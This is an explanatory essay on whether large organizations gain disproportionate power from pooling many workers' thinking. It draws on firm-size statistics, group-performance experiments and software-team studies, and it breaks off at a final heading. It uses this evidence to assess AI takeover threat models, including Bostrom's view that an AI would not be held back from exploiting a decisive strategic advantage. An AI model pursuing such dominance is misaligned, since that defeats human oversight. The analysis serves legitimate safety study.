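# Large Firms, Bureaucracies and States as Evidence on the Returns to Pooling Many Minds

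## What it means for many minds to win out over few

Large organizations can pool the work and judgement of millions of people. Walmart (2026) reports a workforce of about 2.1 million and revenue of $713 billion for fiscal 2026. Amazon (2026) reported net sales of $716.9 billion for 2025, and its sustainability report for that year lists more than 1.5 million employees. The US federal government had 2,017,021 civilian employees in September 2026, according to *Workforce Size & Composition* (2026), a monthly count by the Office of Personnel Management. The Department of War counts 3.4 million service members and civilians, some of whom are also included in the federal civilian total.

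None of these organizations dominates the rest, though each can draw on far more thinking than any individual or small group. Walmart has not taken over Amazon. Both obey the US government, which has slightly fewer civilian staff than Walmart has employees. Despite its many soldiers, that government cannot dictate terms to China and has lost wars to much poorer opponents. If quantity of thought brought power, a few giants should have become far more powerful than everyone else long ago.

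The puzzle matters to people who study advanced AI, because a developer can quickly create a large workforce by running many copies of one model. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, put the number of AI agents working at once in the group that produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, at about 10,000. If pooled human intelligence rarely brings dominance, perhaps a large population of AI workers would not gain it either. A bolder version of this argument holds that corporations already are superintelligences and that the world has coped. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the standard argument for AI catastrophe, treats this as a question of quantity. AI systems that together amount to slightly more than the mathematician John von Neumann probably cannot take over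 the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably can. What happens in the very wide range between them depends on how much each extra mind adds.

### The scaling exponent

Economists use the phrase "returns to scale" for the way output responds when an organization's inputs grow. The narrower quantity at issue here is the returns to aggregated cognition: how much more a group achieves as more thinking workers join it. A power law is the usual way to write it down:

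Y = aN^β

Y is the group's output, N is the number of people, a is what one person produces alone, and β is the scaling exponent. Output per head is then aN^(β−1), which rises with size if β is above 1 and falls if β is below 1. Setting a to 1 gives these totals, with output per head in brackets:

| People | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 (0.87) | 2 (1) | 2.3 (1.15) |
| 100 | 40 (0.40) | 100 (1) | 251 (2.5) |
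| 10,000 | 1,585 (0.16) | 10,000 (1) | 63,096 (6.3) |

The choice of exponent makes a modest difference to a pair of workers and a fortyfold difference to ten thousand.

In real groups, the exponent changes with size. *A Theory of Discrete Hierarchies as Optimal Cost-Adjusted Productivity Organisations* (2019) describes growth that starts faster than linear, then slows to linear or below as communication overloads people's attention. *Collaboration Drives Individual Productivity* (2019) estimated individual work across groups of different sizes and found that an exponent that falls with size fits the data better than a fixed one.

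Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, assume an exponent of 0.7 for an AI company growing from 800 to 4,000 staff and 0.3 for growth from 4,000 to 200,000. On those figures, the fivefold and fiftyfold expansions are each worth about a factor of three. Both exponents are guesses, but even a measured β, if fitted to teams of ten, is a poor guide to an organization of a million. A smaller problem is that fitting over a narrow range can distort the exponent itself. Zarov and colleagues, who fitted exponents to AI teams of one to eight hired specialists, warn that perfectly linear output would have produced a fitted exponent of 0.73 because their N leaves out the agent in charge.

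### Output per head, total output and beating a rival

People who argue about whether big organizations work are often using different measures of success. One person means that output per head falls with size, another that total output keeps rising, and a third is asking whether a large organization beats a smaller one when they compete.

Research on open-source software shows how easily output per person can be confused with total output. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects, counting commits (saved changes to the code) and active developers in the same short periods. Total output grew with an exponent of about 4/3, so doubling the developers multiplied output by about 2.5. *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), a study of a very large number of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, found instead that doubling a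 team cuts average productivity per member by 22% to 30%. Twice as many people at 70% to 78% of the old rate still produce 1.4 to 1.56 times as much, which corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The two studies disagree about whether newcomers raise or lower the average, but in both, larger teams produce more in total.

The word "productivity" has also caused confusion, because it can mean either total output or output per head. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), a reply to critics of the 4/3 result, points out that total output grows faster than headcount whenever β exceeds 1, but output per head does so only if β exceeds 2. Hardly any team meets the second condition, so a researcher who looks for "superlinear productivity" in the per-head sense can find none even in projects where every newcomer makes the others more effective.

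A large organization can also far outproduce a small one even when output per head falls with size. If two organizations do the same work with β = 0.8, one with 100,000 people and the other with 100, the large one produces 10,000 units and the small one about 40. Each person in the large one produces 0.1 units, a quarter of what a person in the small one does, but the large one's total output is 250 times as high. If the people in the small one were ten times as able, the large one would still produce 25 times as much.

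Whether the larger body then wins depends on the contest. Total output decides nearly everything in a war of attrition or a price war, but it matters less in chess. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, cites the game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the World". It also imagines a company the size of Microsoft taking up Go in 2010. The company could have its strongest player compete, but it would not play far above that person's level, and the world champion would win. Large organizations also have to divide their people among many activities. If the 100,000 people in the example compete in a thousand markets, each market gets a hundred of them, the same number as a specialist rival with a hundred people, and the rival's people don't have to report to a head office.

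Grace also notes that contests reward whichever side is ahead, however good both sides are. If prosecutors and defence lawyers both improve, verdicts stay much the same. An organization can therefore double its ability and win no more often than before, if its opponents have doubled theirs.

Beating one rival falls far short of dominating all of them. Writers on AI call a lead large enough for that a *decisive strategic advantage*. Much thinking about AI policy assumes that a sufficiently more advanced AI would give its owner such a lead, according to pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* says the advantage depends on circumstances, so a technology sufficient to conquer the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder to achieve than the power to destroy, since the holder might have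 to be safe from every existing or future attack.

The earlier example shows how demanding this standard can be. The giant outproduces any one small rival 250 to 1, but a thousand such rivals employ the same 100,000 people in total and produce about 40,000 units, four times the giant's output. The rivals would have to act together to use that advantage, and acting together is what takes so much effort in large groups. A thousand separate teams also cannot build an airliner unless somebody makes sure the parts fit together.

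### What large groups lose, and which tasks they can share

*The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (Becker and Murphy, 1994) gives the standard economic account of why teams stop growing. Workers who specialize get better at their narrower tasks, so the gain per member, B(n), rises with the size of the team, n. The cost per member of coordinating the specialists' work, C(n), rises too. Net output per member is B(n) − C(n), and it peaks at the size where one more specialist raises C(n) as much as B(n). In one of the paper's examples, a paediatrician who treated only one childhood disease would know more about it, but parents often do not know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several such doctors to find out. Total output can keep rising well past the size that maximizes output per member, so a team larger than that may still get more done.

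Becker and Murphy include every kind of friction in C(n), even quarrels over who gets what. It is more useful to separate two kinds. *Coordination cost* is the effort lost to communicating, dividing work and fitting it together, even when everyone wants the same thing. For example, two engineers who both want a bridge to succeed may still build halves that don't fit together.

*Agency cost* is the loss that arises because workers or managers pursue interests other than the organization's. The term goes back to Jensen and Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976). According to TheoryHub's *Agency costs*, their definition adds together what the principal (the owner, say) spends on monitoring, what the agent (the manager) spends on assuring the principal of good conduct, and any remaining loss from diverging interests. Better communication does little for an agency problem but can help with a coordination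 problem, for which loyalty does little. A workforce of AI copies might have much less of one problem than of the other.

Tasks also differ in how easily they can be divided. A *parallel task* is one that many workers can share and do at once, such as checking a million invoices. A *serial task* has steps that must be done in order. A drug trial with a five-year follow-up takes five years whether the company employs fifty people or fifty thousand. Most large undertakings mix the two. Arbital gives aircraft design as an example with a huge parallel part, since Boeing's best airliner is far superior to anything one Boeing engineer could design. It says corporate strategy is more like Go, and that companies often choose worse strategies than their cleverest employee would have.

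Human organizations cannot make anyone think faster by adding staff, but AI organizations need not have this limit. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an automated company with 200,000 AI researchers, each running at 50 times human speed, and they count the speed as a separate gain. Evidence from human organizations is relevant to the gain from numbers but much less informative about the gain from speed, because no employer has ever been able to hire people who do a year of work in a week.

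### Why organizations are awkward evidence

Organizations differ in many ways besides size. Amazon took in slightly more than Walmart with perhaps 600,000 fewer people, so a scaling exponent fitted to those two firms would be just below zero. That doesn't show that hiring reduces sales, because the firms do different things with different equipment. Amazon made $128.7 billion of its sales by renting out computing and spent $131.8 billion on property and equipment during the year. Headcount is also a crude measure of thinking, since many of Walmart's 2.1 million people stock shelves and run tills and have no role in planning how to compete with Amazon. The law rules out many of the quicker ways to become dominant, and luck also affects who succeeds. Grace adds money, social standing, allies and evident trustworthiness as sources of power other than intelligence. Success can also cause growth,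 since firms that are doing well hire more people and popular software projects attract volunteers.

A corporation also has organized rivals. As Arbital observes, it exists alongside other corporations of its own size, larger alliances, governments and an opinionated public. All of these consist of people who think at the same speed. If every contender has the same exponent and roughly the same size, none dominates, whatever the exponent is. The absence of a world-ruling company is therefore weaker evidence about β than it seems, but it does count against an exponent well above 1 that holds at every size. At β = 1.2, a firm twice as large as its nearest competitor would get 15% more out of each worker, could use the difference to grow further, and should come to dominate the market.

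An organization might also have the means to dominate and not use them. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to subdue the Soviet Union by force. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports the philosopher Nick Bostrom's view that many of the factors that stop humans from exploiting a decisive advantage would not apply to an artificial system. One such factor is people's reluctance to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. It is far from clear that an American attempt would have succeeded. But if Bostrom is right that such factors hold humans back, the fact that a state did not conquer its rivals is weak evidence that it could not have.

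Finally, successes are overrepresented in the record. Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that their projects are top performers from a much larger population, which probably inflates the 4/3 exponent. Similarly, the Manhattan Project, which took about 100,000 people several years, is famous, while large projects that produced nothing are known mostly to specialists. The bias can also favour small groups, because people remember the garage start-up that beat an industry's established firms and have forgotten nearly all the others.

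## Which tasks gain from more people and by how much

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who joins which group and gives everyone the same work. Their results vary a great deal with the task. In 1972 the psychologist Ivan Steiner classified group tasks by how members' individual performances combine into a result, and researchers still use his scheme. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012) explain in *Group Performance and Leadership* that researchers can apply it by measuring what people achieve alone and then combining those scores according to the task's rule. The combined score is the group's potential, which is what it would achieve if working together neither helped nor hurt its performance.

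### Sums, best members and weakest links

Steiner called a task *additive* if the members' contributions add up, as when people haul a heavy load. The group's potential output grows in proportion to headcount, so β is 1 before any losses.

In a *disjunctive* task the group has to settle on one member's answer, so its potential is that of its best member. A larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional, but the gain from each additional member shrinks quickly. If members are drawn at random from a normal distribution of ability, the best of 10 people is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. On an IQ scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, those are scores of about 123, 138 and 149, and the best of a million would average about 173. An employer that can spot talent at the interview gains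 even less from size, since it can hire only the best candidate.

Adding people helps more when the problem is very hard, provided each person has some chance of solving it alone. If that chance is p, the chance that at least one of N people working independently solves it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 50%, a third person raises the chance from 75% to 87.5%, and a twenty-first adds less than one in a million. At p = 0.01%, a thousand people have a chance of about 9.5%, which is nearly a thousand times one person's.

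The group also has to recognize the right answer when somebody offers it. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck describe a 1954 experiment in which the psychologist Paul Torrance gave problems to US Air Force crews of a pilot, a navigator and a gunner. One crew in ten failed to adopt the solution when the pilot had found it beforehand, compared with a third when the gunner had. This problem may be worse in a large company, which has many more ranks than an aircrew.

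In a *conjunctive* task every member has to succeed, so the weakest member limits the group's potential. Climbers on a single rope, for example, go at the pace of the slowest. Adding people lowers the potential, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody very weak. The table shows how potential changes with group size in each type of task, with members chosen at random and one person's output set at 1.

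| People | Additive: total output | Disjunctive: best member | Conjunctive: weakest member | Chance that all succeed, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.5 SD above the mean | 1.5 SD below | 90% |
| 100 | 100 | 2.5 SD above | 2.5 SD below | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.2 SD above | 3.2 SD below | 0.004% |

Organizations can reduce the effects shown in the last two columns by dividing the work. A climbing party can send its strongest members ahead to fix ropes for the others, and a factory can employ inspectors so that one worker's mistake does not ruin the product. These measures work, but they occupy people who could be doing other work.

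### Votes and averages

A group can also combine everyone's judgement by voting or taking an average. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority vote can be much more accurate than a single voter. If each voter is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% in a group of 101. But voting makes a group less accurate than its members if each is wrong more often than right. If 101 voters are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

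The weak point is independence. People who took the same courses and read the same reports tend to make the same mistakes, and extra votes do not remove a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose that N people estimate some quantity, that each person's error has variance σ², and that any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. For n independent people it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the *effective team size*, the number of independent minds that would carry as much information as the group:

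N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) trace the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey samples and use it to build a scaling law for teams of debating language models.

With 100 people and a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the effective team size is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. As N grows, the effective size approaches 1/ρ, which is 5, so expanding the team to a million people with the same correlation would add only about 0.2. Halving the correlation to 0.1 would raise the effective size of the original hundred to 9.2. An organization with a hundred analysts would therefore do better to replace some of them with people who think differently than to hire thousands more of the same kind. This limit applies only to judgements that the group pools, so a hundred people with highly correlated opinions can still check a hundred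 times as many invoices as one person.

Discussion ought to work better than averaging people's judgements, because it lets them share facts too. Psychologists test this with a task called a hidden profile. For example, three committee members choose among three job candidates. All three know the best candidate's drawbacks, but each of that candidate's strengths is known to only one of them, so nobody favours the best candidate at the start. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck report that most groups never find the right choice. Groups bargain over their initial preferences and spend their time on facts that everyone already knows. They do better when their members disagree at the outset, even if none of the competing preferences is correct.

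### Serial steps and communication

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl worked out how far serial steps limit machines with many processors, and his formula applies equally well to people. If a fraction s of a job is serial and the rest divides perfectly, N workers finish it faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of a task is serial, 20 workers finish it about 10 times as fast as one, 100 about 17 times as fast and 1,000 about 19.6 times as fast. No number of workers can be more than 20 times as fast, because adding workers doesn't shorten the serial 5%.

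Amdahl's formula rearranges to N/(1 + (N − 1)s), which is the formula for effective team size with s in place of ρ. A 20% serial share limits a hundred workers to a speed-up of 4.8, just as a correlation of 0.2 limits a hundred judges to the information that 4.8 independent judges would provide. The local exponent β (the percentage gain in speed from 1% more workers) falls as the team grows, as researchers find in real teams. At s = 5%, it is about 0.66 for a team of ten, 0.16 for a hundred and 0.02 for a thousand.

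Amdahl's law assumes the size of the job is fixed. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with bigger machines take on bigger problems, in which the serial part may be a smaller share. Large organizations also take on bigger problems, as Boeing does when it uses its engineers to design airliners rather than to design something simple more quickly.

Conversation is a serial step because only one person can speak at a time. Experimenters test brainstorming by comparing a group talking in one room with the same number of people writing alone, whose lists they merge without duplicates. According to Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck, the talking groups hardly ever produce as many ideas, and their ideas are no better on average. The main cause is having to wait for a turn to speak, which groups typing into a shared chat avoid.

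Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which programmers call Brooks's law. Newcomers need training, which takes up the time of people who are already behind. They also add to the work of communication, the book's central subject. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, which means 10 pairs among 5 people, 45 among 10, and 499,500 among 1,000. Few organizations let the number of links grow so fast. If everyone except the head has one manager, 1,000 people need only 999 reporting lines, although messages then have to pass through several people.

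Later research on software supports Brooks's account of the mechanism. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) summarizes a study by Scholtes and colleagues of 58 open-source projects with more than 30,000 developers. Output per developer fell as teams grew, and the size of the drop was related to the density of the co-editing network, meaning how many programmers were changing one another's code. *Oops!... I did it again* (2025), an attempt to replicate the much larger GitHub study *Big Data = Big Insights?*, notes that the original study found the same decline using several independent measures of productivity.

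Results are less consistent across kinds of project. *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2024) reviews one study that found economies of scale in projects written in Java and Visual Basic, and diseconomies only in those written in PL/I. Another found that output in open-source projects grows faster than headcount, though the effect weakens once a team has more than ten members. A third found that teams were more productive when a few developers did most of the work and the rest contributed occasionally. Brooks had recommended a similar "surgical team", in which one chief programmer does the critical work and the others assist.

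This evidence doesn't establish Brooks's law as he stated it, which is that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The GitHub researchers concluded that the law holds, but the larger teams in their data still got more done in total, which should bring the finish closer. Comparing average productivity across team sizes also hardly tests the effect of adding people partway through a late project.

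### Lost coordination and lost effort

Rope-pulling experiments isolate these losses in a task that needs no discussion and almost no planning. Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, ran the first ones. Psychologists relied for decades on a German summary of his work until Kravitz and Martin located the original article. Their paper, *Ringelmann rediscovered* (1986), dates the measurements to the 1880s and notes that comparing groups with individuals was only a side interest. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) gives the summary's figures. One person pulled with a force of 63 kg, three with 160 kg and eight with 248 kg, so members of the group of eight pulled, on average, at 49% of their solo strength.

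Steiner noticed that the loss grows with the number of pairs, as Brooks's argument would predict. Three people fell 29 kg short of their combined strength and eight fell 256 kg short, or 9 to 10 kg per pair in both groups. The pattern cannot hold for much larger teams, because at 9 kg per pair a team of fifteen would exert no force.

Ringelmann put the loss down mainly to poor coordination, such as people pulling at different moments. *The Ringelmann Effect* (Ingham, Levinger and colleagues, 1974) tested whether people were also trying less hard. The researchers first repeated the experiment with 102 male students in groups of six, using a wooden frame with footrests to stop anyone slipping. Pairs pulled at 91% of their solo strength per head, groups of three at 82% and groups of six at 78%, so the decline nearly stopped after the third person. The researchers then blindfolded 36 other students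 and told them that up to five people were pulling behind them, but those people only swayed the rope and grunted. The students pulled at 85% of their solo strength when they believed they were in a group of three and at 86% when they believed they were in a group of six. Because they were actually pulling alone, their whole loss came from reduced effort, and it was most of the loss seen in the real groups. These results suggest that reduced effort mattered more than poor coordination, although Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck cite the paper as evidence that coordination is largely to blame.

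Latane and colleagues noticed that when fewer people were pulling, more were watching, so an audience might have spurred on the solo pullers. They kept the audience constant and had students shout as loudly as they could, wearing blindfolds and headphones so that they could not tell who else was shouting. Real groups of six produced 36% as much sound per person as people shouting alone. Students who wrongly believed that five others were shouting with them reached 74%. The researchers attributed about half the loss to reduced effort and half to poor coordination, though part of what they counted as poor coordination was sound waves cancelling each other.

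Effort per head in the sham groups fell roughly as N^−0.14, so total effort grew with an exponent of 0.86. Results from the real rope-pulling groups of six also imply a β of 0.86, and Ringelmann's results for groups of eight imply 0.66. All of these figures come from very small groups doing a tedious task for a stranger.

Lost effort is an agency cost, the laboratory counterpart of the free-riding that economists model in firms. It seems avoidable. Latane and colleagues point to Israel's kibbutzim, collective farms where cows gave 21% more milk in 1963 than cows in the country's other herds.

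### Real groups against their best members

*The Task Space* reports an experiment with 1,231 people on 20 tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. Participants worked alone, in threes or in sixes, and the researchers compared each group with an equal number of people who had worked alone. Groups outscored a randomly chosen member of that comparison set in 93% of conditions but outscored its best member in only 26%. They did well when members could check an answer, as in unscrambling words, and badly on moral dilemmas. When asked for ways to sort foods into categories, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual, a small gain for three or six times as many people. Steiner's categories alone predicted the results less well than a fuller list of 24 task features, so they are only a rough guide.

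The psychologists Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck object that experiments like these underrate groups, because the experiments usually give strangers only one or two attempts at a task together. They compare this to judging a car by fitting four random wheels and timing it over the first ten metres.

Some groups may be better than others at nearly everything. Woolley and four colleagues argued this in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups* (2010). They put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and gave them puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor, c, captured the tendency. This factor had little to do with the average or highest intelligence in the group. It was more closely related to how well members read other people's emotions and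 how evenly they shared the talking.

In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Crede and Howardson (2017) argued that the evidence did not yet justify belief in a general factor of collective intelligence, known as c. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) defended the factor in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) pooled eight samples containing 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between c and performance on a separate task, so c accounted for about 7% of the variation in that performance. That looks more like a modest effect than a group equivalent of IQ. The original groups had at most five members, so it is unclear whether anything similar would hold for groups of five thousand.

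Size may also affect what a group attempts. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They gave a paper a high disruption score if later authors cited it without citing its references, which suggests that it displaced earlier work, and a low score if later authors cited both. Scores fell steadily as teams grew, and much of the fall appeared when the same people moved from smaller teams to larger ones. Large teams attracted attention sooner, mostly by building on recent and popular work. One weakness of the measure is that a long reference list can lower a paper's score by giving later authors more chances to cite something on it. Small teams also could not necessarily have done the large teams' work, since some projects, such as a gravitational-wave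 detector, need hundreds of people.

Chess is a good test of what extra people add when the final choice can't be divided among them. In 1999, more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries played a game against Garry Kasparov over the internet, choosing one move a day by plurality vote. Four young players advised them, and strong Russian grandmasters posted analysis. Kasparov won in 62 moves. The best of 50,000 players picked at random would be about 4.2 standard deviations above average, but Kasparov was the best of many millions.

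The crowd still played far better than its typical member. Kasparov wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game. Much of the credit belongs to Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser who collected the volunteers' analysis into one constantly updated tree of variations. Thousands of people with computers could examine variations in parallel, but they could not divide up the choice of move in the same way. The voters mostly left that choice to Krush, adopting her recommendation on every turn from the 10th to the 50th. Later computer analysis showed that the position was still a draw at that point. On move 54 Étienne Bacrot, another of the advisers, recommended a queen move that would have kept it drawn. The voters chose Krush's pawn move instead, which lost the game.

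## Firm sizes, growth rates and lifespans

Companies can grow to a million employees and compete for decades, and governments count nearly all of them. If adding people made an organization much more effective per person, the largest firms should have grown faster than the rest.

### A few giants and millions of small firms

About 1,200 firms, 0.02% of the total, employed 30% of American workers in 2021, according to lecture slides by Fukui (2025). Using data on all tax-paying firms in the United States, Axtell (2001) found in *Zipf distribution of US firm sizes* that the share of firms larger than a given size s is roughly proportional to 1/s. Firms with at least 3,000 employees should therefore be about a third as common as firms with at least 1,000.

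If the share of firms larger than s is proportional to s^−ζ, economists say that firm sizes follow a *Pareto distribution*, or *Zipf's law* in the special case of ζ = 1. A lower ζ means more very large firms. *Power Laws in Economics and Finance* (Gabaix, 2008) reports Axtell's published estimate of ζ as 1.059. An earlier draft of Axtell's paper, *U.S. Firm Sizes are Zipf Distributed* (2001), gives 1.008 for size by employees, 1.039 for size by revenue, and 0.963 when the count includes 15.5 million businesses with no employees.

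The draft also contains the number of firms in each size class in 1997. The table compares those counts with the 1/s rule, starting from the 7,408 firms with at least 1,094 employees.

| Employees, at least | Firms in 1997 | Firms expected under 1/s |
|---|---|---|
| 122 | 75,824 | 66,429 |
| 365 | 22,311 | 22,204 |
| 1,094 | 7,408 | 7,408 |
| 3,281 | 2,499 | 2,470 |
| 9,842 | 842 | 823 |
| 29,525 | 232 | 274 |
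| 88,574 | 54 | 91 |
| 265,721 | 6 | 30 |

The rule is almost exact between 365 and 10,000 employees. Larger firms are scarcer than it implies, and at the top there were 6 where it implies 30, or 22 with ζ = 1.059. Gabaix suggests that antitrust laws may explain the shortfall. Whatever the reason, the largest firms had not grown disproportionately large.

In *On the U.S. Firm and Establishment Size Distributions* (2018), Kondo, Lewis and Stella argue that fitting a line to plotted counts, as Axtell did, is a poor test of the distribution's exact shape. Using confidential Census records and a stricter method, they found that a lognormal distribution (a bell curve of the logarithm of size) fits better than a Pareto, even far into the upper tail. In the published version, *Heavy tailed but not Zipf* (2023), they found that combining the two fits better still. The dispute matters little to whether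 size brings strength, because chance alone can produce either shape.

### How chance produces giants

In 1931 the French economist Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's percentage growth does not depend on its size. Under *Gibrat's law*, a shop with 10 employees and a chain with 100,000 are equally likely to grow by 20% next year.

Suppose that every year each firm either doubles, with a probability of 1/3, or halves, with a probability of 2/3. The average size stays the same, since 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. But some firms happen to double many times, so the sizes form a lognormal distribution that widens every year.

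A minimum firm size stops the widening. Suppose a one-person firm cannot halve, so it stays the same size in a bad year. The distribution stops changing once the number of firms moving up from each size to the next equals the number moving back down. If n₁ firms have one worker and n₂ have two, then n₁/3 firms move up each year and 2n₂/3 move down, so n₂ must be half of n₁. The same reasoning applies to firms of two and four workers, four and eight, and so on. Each doubling of size therefore halves the number of firms, which is Zipf's law.

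Gabaix gives the general version. Let each firm's size, measured relative to the average, be multiplied every year by a random factor γ. A firm will be larger than x next year if it is larger than x/γ now. If the share of firms above x has settled at k/x^ζ, then

k/x^ζ = E[k(γ/x)^ζ], and therefore E[γ^ζ] = 1

where E means the average over all values of γ. Relative sizes cannot grow on average, so E[γ] = 1, and the equation holds at ζ = 1. The lower bound makes a small difference, because firms at the bound can only grow and the others must shrink slightly to compensate. With a minimum size of S_min and an average of S̄, the exponent is

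ζ = 1/(1 − S_min/S̄)

If the average firm is 20 times as big as the smallest, ζ is about 1.05, very close to Axtell's figure. Entry and exit can take the place of the lower bound. If firms die at random and new ones replace them, ζ is again close to 1 as long as the newcomers are small or deaths are rare.

In these models, no firm is better than any other, and the giants have just had more good years. The economist Robert Lucas suggested instead that firm sizes reflect the distribution of managerial ability, in which case the largest firms would also be the best run. Either explanation would account for giants, so their existence doesn't show whether size, or anything else about them, makes them more productive.

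Luck probably doesn't fully explain firm sizes. Axtell (2006), in *Firm Sizes*, calls random-growth models "fables" because the fluctuations in them look quite different from those of real firms. Growth in these models can also be too slow. Luttmer (2010), in *On the Mechanics of Firm Growth*, calculates that if growth comes from many independent shocks within each firm, a few large firms can take hundreds of years to emerge. Amazon, founded in 1994, reached 1.5 million employees in about thirty years.

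The size distribution is harder to reconcile with growth that rises strongly with size. If each doubling in size added one percentage point to a firm's annual growth rate, a firm twice as large as its rival would be four times as large after 48 years, 16 times after 96 and 256 times after 144. Eventually one firm would employ nearly everybody. But Axtell got similar results for 1992 and 1997, and Amaral, Buldyrev and colleagues (1996) found in *Scaling behavior in economics* that the sizes of listed US manufacturers kept much the same distribution from 1974 to 1993.

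### Do large firms grow faster?

Studies that measure growth directly have reached conflicting results on whether larger firms grow faster. Amaral and colleagues summarize the earlier studies. Singh and Whittington, who measured size by assets, found that growth rises slightly with size. Evans and Hall, who measured size by number of employees, found that it falls slightly. Dunne and colleagues found that growth falls with size among single-site firms but rises modestly among multi-site firms, because larger multi-site firms fail less often.

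In their own data, Amaral and colleagues found no significant relationship between firm size and growth. Firms twice as large grew slightly faster in some years and slightly slower in others, always by less than 0.7 percentage points. A steady advantage of half a point would be hard to detect in data this noisy but would still matter over a century. A firm that is more productive because of its size could also pay the extra profit to its owners instead of expanding.

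*Firm Growth through New Establishments* (Hyatt, Mukoyama and Sager, 2022) found that average American firm size grew between 1990 and 2014 mainly because firms, especially very large ones, added establishments. A chain that opens its thousandth shop is repeating something that already works, which is a parallel task with an exponent near 1, so it can grow without having to make a larger team work together.

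### How connected a firm's parts are

Gibrat's law fails more clearly for the spread of growth rates. Large firms have fewer very good and very bad years than small ones. Amaral and colleagues found that the standard deviation of annual growth, σ, falls with size S as

σ ∝ S^−b

with b about 0.20 for sales and 0.18 for employees. (Researchers usually write β for b, but it is unrelated to the scaling exponent.) If a firm were a collection of equal, independent units, b would be 0.5, because good and bad luck in different units would cancel. A firm 100 times as large as another would then have a tenth of its spread. At b = 0.2 it has about 40%.

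One explanation is that the units of a firm rise and fall together because they share managers, a brand and often customers. The firm therefore has far fewer independent units than its organization chart shows. At b = 0.2, a firm of N equal units is as volatile as one with N^0.4 independent units, which is about 6 for a firm of 100 units and 40 for a firm of 10,000. By the same calculation used for effective team size, the average correlation between units would be 0.15 in the smaller firm and 0.025 in the larger, so the units of bigger firms would be more loosely connected.

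Riccaboni, Pammolli and colleagues (2009), in *The Size Variance Relationship of Business Firm Growth Rates*, showed that b can be low even if a firm's units are independent. If the units vary greatly in size, the firm's growth depends mostly on the largest. For example, a drug company with 100 independent products, one of which brings in half its sales, is about as volatile as a company with four equal products. In their model, independent units of realistically uneven size produce values of b from 0.14 to 0.2, and the model fit sales data for individual products. Gabaix adds that b may be partly an artefact of using listed companies. Small firms often go public because they might grow very quickly, so small listed firms may be unusually volatile. A low b is therefore weak evidence that central management links a firm's parts.

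### How long companies last

If size or experience made companies steadily stronger, old and large ones would rarely disappear. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) followed more than 25,000 listed North American companies from 1950 to 2009. Half of any group had disappeared after about a decade. The risk hardly changed with age, so a company listed for forty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for five. *On the Mortality of Companies* (Richmond and Roehner, 2022) used American and British data that included start-ups and found instead that mortality falls for the first 20 to 30 years and then rises.

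Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the firm deaths that Daepp and colleagues counted, while bankruptcy and liquidation together accounted for only 8%. After a merger, many of the same people keep working in a larger firm, so a short corporate life does not necessarily mean that the organization stopped being useful.

The very largest companies last longer. In *Superstar Firms Through the Generations*, Ma, Pugsley and colleagues (2025) compared *Fortune* magazine's 1955 list of the 500 largest US industrial companies with its 2018 list of the 1,000 largest US companies of all kinds. They found that 21% of the 1955 companies were on the 2018 list, another 21% had become part of a company that was, and the rest, more than half, had dropped out. Daepp and colleagues estimated that 5.8% of companies disappear each year, and at that rate fewer than 3% would still exist after 63 years.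 The two studies cover different kinds of company, but the gap is wide.

Ma and colleagues also found that most of the top manufacturers of 1917, 1955 and 2018 date from the same period, 1880 to 1920. The median age of the largest industrial firms rose from about 30 years in 1917 to 60 in 1955 and 100 in 2018. The researchers' explanation is that new technology made large-scale production profitable, and the firms that adopted it early kept learning from experience. Luck alone would not keep firms from one generation among the largest for a century. The largest retailers show no such pattern, perhaps because competitors can copy a shop more easily than a factory.

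### Research in large and small firms

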